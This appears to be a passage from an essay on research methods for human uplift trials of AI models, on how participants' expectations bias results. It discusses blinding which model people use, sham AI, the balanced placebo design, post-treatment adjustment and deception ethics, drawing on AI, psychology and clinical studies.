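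The smaller figure is useful to a developer whose older model is already public. But if developers compare each model only with the previous one, five releases that each add 4 points will look like five small steps rather than a 20-point rise. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. Adding a third group with only the internet avoids this problem. Anthropic included such a group in its virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview.

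Research on brain training shows that an active comparator doesn't guarantee equal expectations. In studies of whether action video games sharpen attention, control participants often played a slower game such as Tetris. In 2013 the psychologist Walter Boot and colleagues showed people videos of the games and asked which mental abilities each would improve. People expected the action game to improve performance on the same kinds of test that had shown gains in earlier studies, so expectation could explain those gains. AI researchers could run the same check by describing the two models being compared to people outside the study and asking how well participants would do with each.

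Even if both groups have equal expectations, those expectations may affect their outcomes differently. *Knowledge gaps in psychedelic medicalisation* describes a trial comparing the psychedelic psilocybin with the antidepressant escitalopram. Patients with higher expectations improved more on escitalopram, but not on psilocybin. This finding comes from an unpublished secondary analysis, so it is only weak evidence that expectations can matter more for one treatment than for another.

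### Hiding which model people have

Researchers can also hide which model each participant is using. If they tell everyone "you will get one of several models", the groups start with the same beliefs and the researchers don't have to lie.

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to use the image generator DALL-E 2 or one of two versions of the newer DALL-E 3, without telling them which. They asked participants to reproduce a picture in at least ten attempts. Software scored the similarity, so a human grader's expectations could not bias the results.

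People with DALL-E 3 did better. Replaying the prompts people had written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3 produced 51% of the improvement, and the other 49% came from people adapting their prompts to the better model. Hiding which model people have therefore equalises what they believe at the start, but not how they behave once they see what the model can do. Some of the adaptation was presumably skill, and some may have been extra effort because the results seemed worth it, but the replay can't separate the two. It also works only when a prompt leads directly to the final product. Researchers can't replay the questions a novice asks during laboratory work, because each one depends on the last answer and on what happened at the bench.

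Users may also recognise the weaker model. Suppose it makes an obvious mistake in 10% of answers and the stronger model in 2%, and anyone who sees a mistake concludes that they have the weaker one. After 5 answers, 41% of the weaker model's users and 10% of the stronger model's users will think so. After 30 answers, the figures are 96% and 45%. Concealment therefore works best in short trials, although it may last longer with novices. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) questions whether non-experts can reliably tell how well a model performs, and a beginner in biology may not notice bad advice until an experiment fails.

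### Several levels of access

Believing they have AI should help participants about equally whichever model they use. If results keep improving with better models, this belief is a poor explanation for the improvement.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) randomly assigned 300 professional translators to one of 13 models or to no AI. With each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale. Averaged over the 13 models, having AI raised grades by only 0.2 points, which chance could explain. Belief in AI alone would have produced a jump in every AI group and little difference between models. But the translators practised with their model before each task, partly to learn how good it was, so their confidence could have risen with the model's quality.

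Merali's second experiment (2025), published under the same main title, did find a jump among more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Having any AI raised their grades by 0.6 points out of 7, but newer models did not raise them further. Belief could produce this pattern. It could also arise because people stop improving their work once it is good enough, which is Merali's explanation. Newer models did save time, about 8% for each year of progress. That estimate seems to include the group without AI, which Merali coded as if it had a model from November 2022, so part of the 8% may come from having AI at all.

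The drawback of this design is that each group is small. Dividing 500 people equally among 13 models and a control group leaves about 36 in each, which is enough to estimate a trend but not to compare two particular models.

### Sham AI and sham surgery

Comparing a sham AI with no AI measures the effect of belief, and comparing a real model with the sham measures the value of real answers. In short tasks, a sham changes people's predictions much more than their performance, as von Felten and colleagues found with a computer mouse. A convincing sham is hard to build for tasks that last hours. If its answers are vague, it wastes users' time and they may do worse than people with no AI, which would make the real model look better than it is.

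*Principles and Guidelines* suggests a placeholder interface with the same layout but the AI features switched off. This removes differences in screen design, but participants will not mistake it for AI.

Some surgical trials have used sham operations to blind patients. In 2002 Bruce Moseley and colleagues reported a trial of 180 patients with arthritis of the knee. Some had real keyhole surgery, while others had only cuts in the skin as the surgeon imitated the procedure. Over two years, the real operations relieved pain no better than the sham. The patients knew when they enrolled that they might get a sham, but 44% of those eligible had refused to take part. An uplift trial could ask for the same informed consent. Blinding participants would be harder than getting their consent, because they read every answer the chatbot gives, whereas a sedated patient can't watch the surgeon work.

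### The balanced placebo design

Psychologists have long used the balanced placebo design to study alcohol, caffeine and nicotine. It varies what people receive separately from what researchers tell them. In an uplift trial, researchers would randomly assign each person to a strong or weak model, and then randomly choose which of the two to say it was. Here are some invented success rates:

| | Told "strong" | Told "weak" | Effect of belief |
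|---|---|---|---|
| Given strong model | 30% | 24% | 6 points |
| Given weak model | 20% | 14% | 6 points |
| Effect of model | 10 points | 10 points | |

The strong model adds 10 points regardless of what participants believe, and believing they have it adds 6 points regardless of which model they use. An ordinary unblinded trial would include only the two groups told the truth about their model. It would show a difference of 16 points (30% against 14%), overstating the model's own effect by 60%.

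The 16 points may be closer to the effect of releasing the model, because real users would know it was strong. But some of the 6 points could come from disappointment among people told their model was weak. A third description, such as "you will get one of two models", would help to separate disappointment from optimism. *Drug\*placebo interaction effect may bias clinical trials interpretation* (Hammami, Hammami and colleagues, 2016) included a description of this kind in a study of 480 volunteers, some of whom were told that they would get either the drug or a placebo. Suppose that people given the neutral description succeeded 28% of the time with the strong model and 18% with the weak one. Optimism would then add 2 points and disappointment would subtract 4. The effect of release, without the disappointment, would be 30 − 18 = 12 points.

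Real effects may not add up as these invented ones do. Lund, Vase and colleagues (2014), in *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects*, injected salt water into volunteers' jaw muscles to cause pain, sometimes giving them a painkiller and sometimes misleading them about whether they had received one. The painkiller's hidden effect (its effect when volunteers didn't know they had received it) and the placebo effect added up to 6,279 units of pain relief, but volunteers who knowingly received the painkiller got only 5,455. Subtracting the placebo effect of 1,626 from 5,455 would understate the painkiller's hidden effect by about 18%. The gap was barely significant (P = 0.049), so the 18% is not a reliable estimate for other studies.

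With AI, belief and quality could interact more strongly, because people act on the advice. Suppose people who trust a weak model follow its mistakes, so that only 10% of those told "strong" but given the weak model succeed. Believing the model is strong then adds 6 points with the strong model and subtracts 4 with the weak one. The average effect of belief is only 1 point because these two effects nearly cancel. The two truthfully informed groups still differ by 16 points, but the model's effect is now 20 points among people told "strong" and 10 among people told "weak", so a single number can't describe the model's contribution.

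The design also needs many participants. To have a 90% chance of detecting each effect in the original table, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, researchers would need about 220 people for the 16-point difference, 580 for the model's 10-point effect and 1,600 for the 6-point effect of belief. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, testing whether the effects interact takes roughly four times as many people as testing a main effect of the same size. The median trial in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had 110 participants.

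The descriptions may also fail to change what participants expect. Kloft and colleagues found that people still expected a sham AI to help after reading that it made users perform worse. If describing a model as "weak" doesn't lower expectations, the trial will show no effect of belief because beliefs never changed. Researchers can check this by asking participants, after they read the description but before they use the model, what they expect. A computer should deliver the description, since a staff member who knows it is false may reveal that.

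### Adjusting for what participants expect

Researchers who can't change expectations can measure them and try to correct the result with statistics, but this can make the estimate worse. Of the solutions Paskov and colleagues list, analysis after the trial is the only one they link to expectancy effects, and they warn that it can't replace good design.

Adjusting for participants' guesses about which model they had can remove a real effect. Suppose participants aren't told whether they have the strong or the weak model, and their beliefs about which one they have don't affect their performance. With the strong model, 30 of 100 people succeed, compared with 20 of 100 with the weak one. Afterwards, everyone who succeeded guesses "strong" and everyone who failed guesses "weak". If the analyst compares only people who made the same guess, the 10-point difference between the models disappears,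 because everyone who guessed "strong" succeeded and everyone who guessed "weak" failed, whichever model they had.

*The difference between ‘placebo group’ and ‘placebo control’* (Szigeti, Nutt and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more refined correction, which sorts participants by treatment and guess, then resamples them so that half the guesses are right, as in a perfectly blind trial. In simulations of a treatment that worked only through belief, the usual analysis gave a significant result in 78% of trials and the corrected one in 3%. But the simulated patients guessed from side effects, not from how much they had improved. Applied to the example above, the method would give about 2.6 points instead of 10. Asking people why they guessed as they did, as *Expectancy Effects Cannot Be Neglected in MDMA-Assisted Therapy Research* recommends, would help less in an uplift trial than in a drug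 trial, because useful answers are the main clue to which model a person has.

Comparing participants by the expectations they report during a trial can be misleading, even if those expectations are not guesses. Suppose AI has no effect, and half the people in each arm are skilled and succeed 40% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time. After the first session, researchers ask who expects to succeed. Without AI, only the skilled people say yes. With AI, half of the others say yes too. Among those who said yes, the success rate is 40% without AI and 30% with it, so AI appears harmful even though it has no effect. If a frustrating AI had lowered expectations instead, the same comparison could make it look helpful.

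Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain that adjusting for anything the treatment may have changed can bias the result by any amount, in either direction. They found the practice in 35 of 75 experimental papers in leading political science journals. Dropping participants for what they did after assignment is the same kind of mistake. Jahani and colleagues removed 166 of their 2,059 participants, for reasons that included submitting too few prompts. People with the weaker image generator may have been more likely to give up, and so to be removed. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends reporting results with and without an adjustment for time spent. Only the unadjusted result can be read as the effect of AI access, because AI can change how long people work.

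Measuring expectations before assignment is safer because the AI can't yet have affected them. Researchers could ask all participants how well they would do with and without AI, then check whether AI helps those who expected a larger benefit more. Even if it does, their optimism may not be the cause, since optimists may also be better at using AI. Measuring expectations again later is worthwhile to show how they changed, as long as researchers don't use the later answers to adjust the main result.

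### Deception and consent

A balanced placebo design requires researchers to lie to half the participants, whereas concealing a model's name only withholds information. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, draw the same distinction for drug trials. Patients in an ordinary blinded trial know that they may get a placebo, but researchers using the balanced design tell two of the four groups something false. Miller and colleagues knew of no trial that had used the design with patients.

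The American Psychological Association's rules allow deception only if the study's value justifies it and no honest method is feasible. Researchers must not deceive people about likely physical pain or severe distress. They must also explain the deception as early as they can and let participants withdraw their data. Miller and colleagues think these rules are not enough, because people who don't know about the deception can't decide whether to accept it. They recommend a consent form saying that the researchers have intentionally misdescribed parts of the study, that an ethics committee has checked the description of the main risks, and that the researchers will explain the deception afterwards.

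A participant who reads that form may doubt the claim that a model is strong, and the study needs participants to believe it. Miller and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who learned that psychologists occasionally use deception were as anxious about promised electric shocks as students who had not. That warning was much vaguer than the one they propose, so the experiment is weak evidence that participants would still believe the claim after reading the form.

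Participants who are deceived into believing that a weak model is strong may follow a dangerous instruction from it in a laboratory, so researchers should use this kind of deception only for tasks where bad advice can't hurt anyone.

Researchers could also vary participants' expectations without saying anything false. Most models do well on some tests and badly on others, so researchers could give everyone the same model, tell half of them about a test on which it beat experts, and tell the rest about one it failed. This is still selective enough to need ethical review and a full explanation afterwards. The design would measure the effect of belief for one model, though the effect would probably be smaller than a lie would produce.
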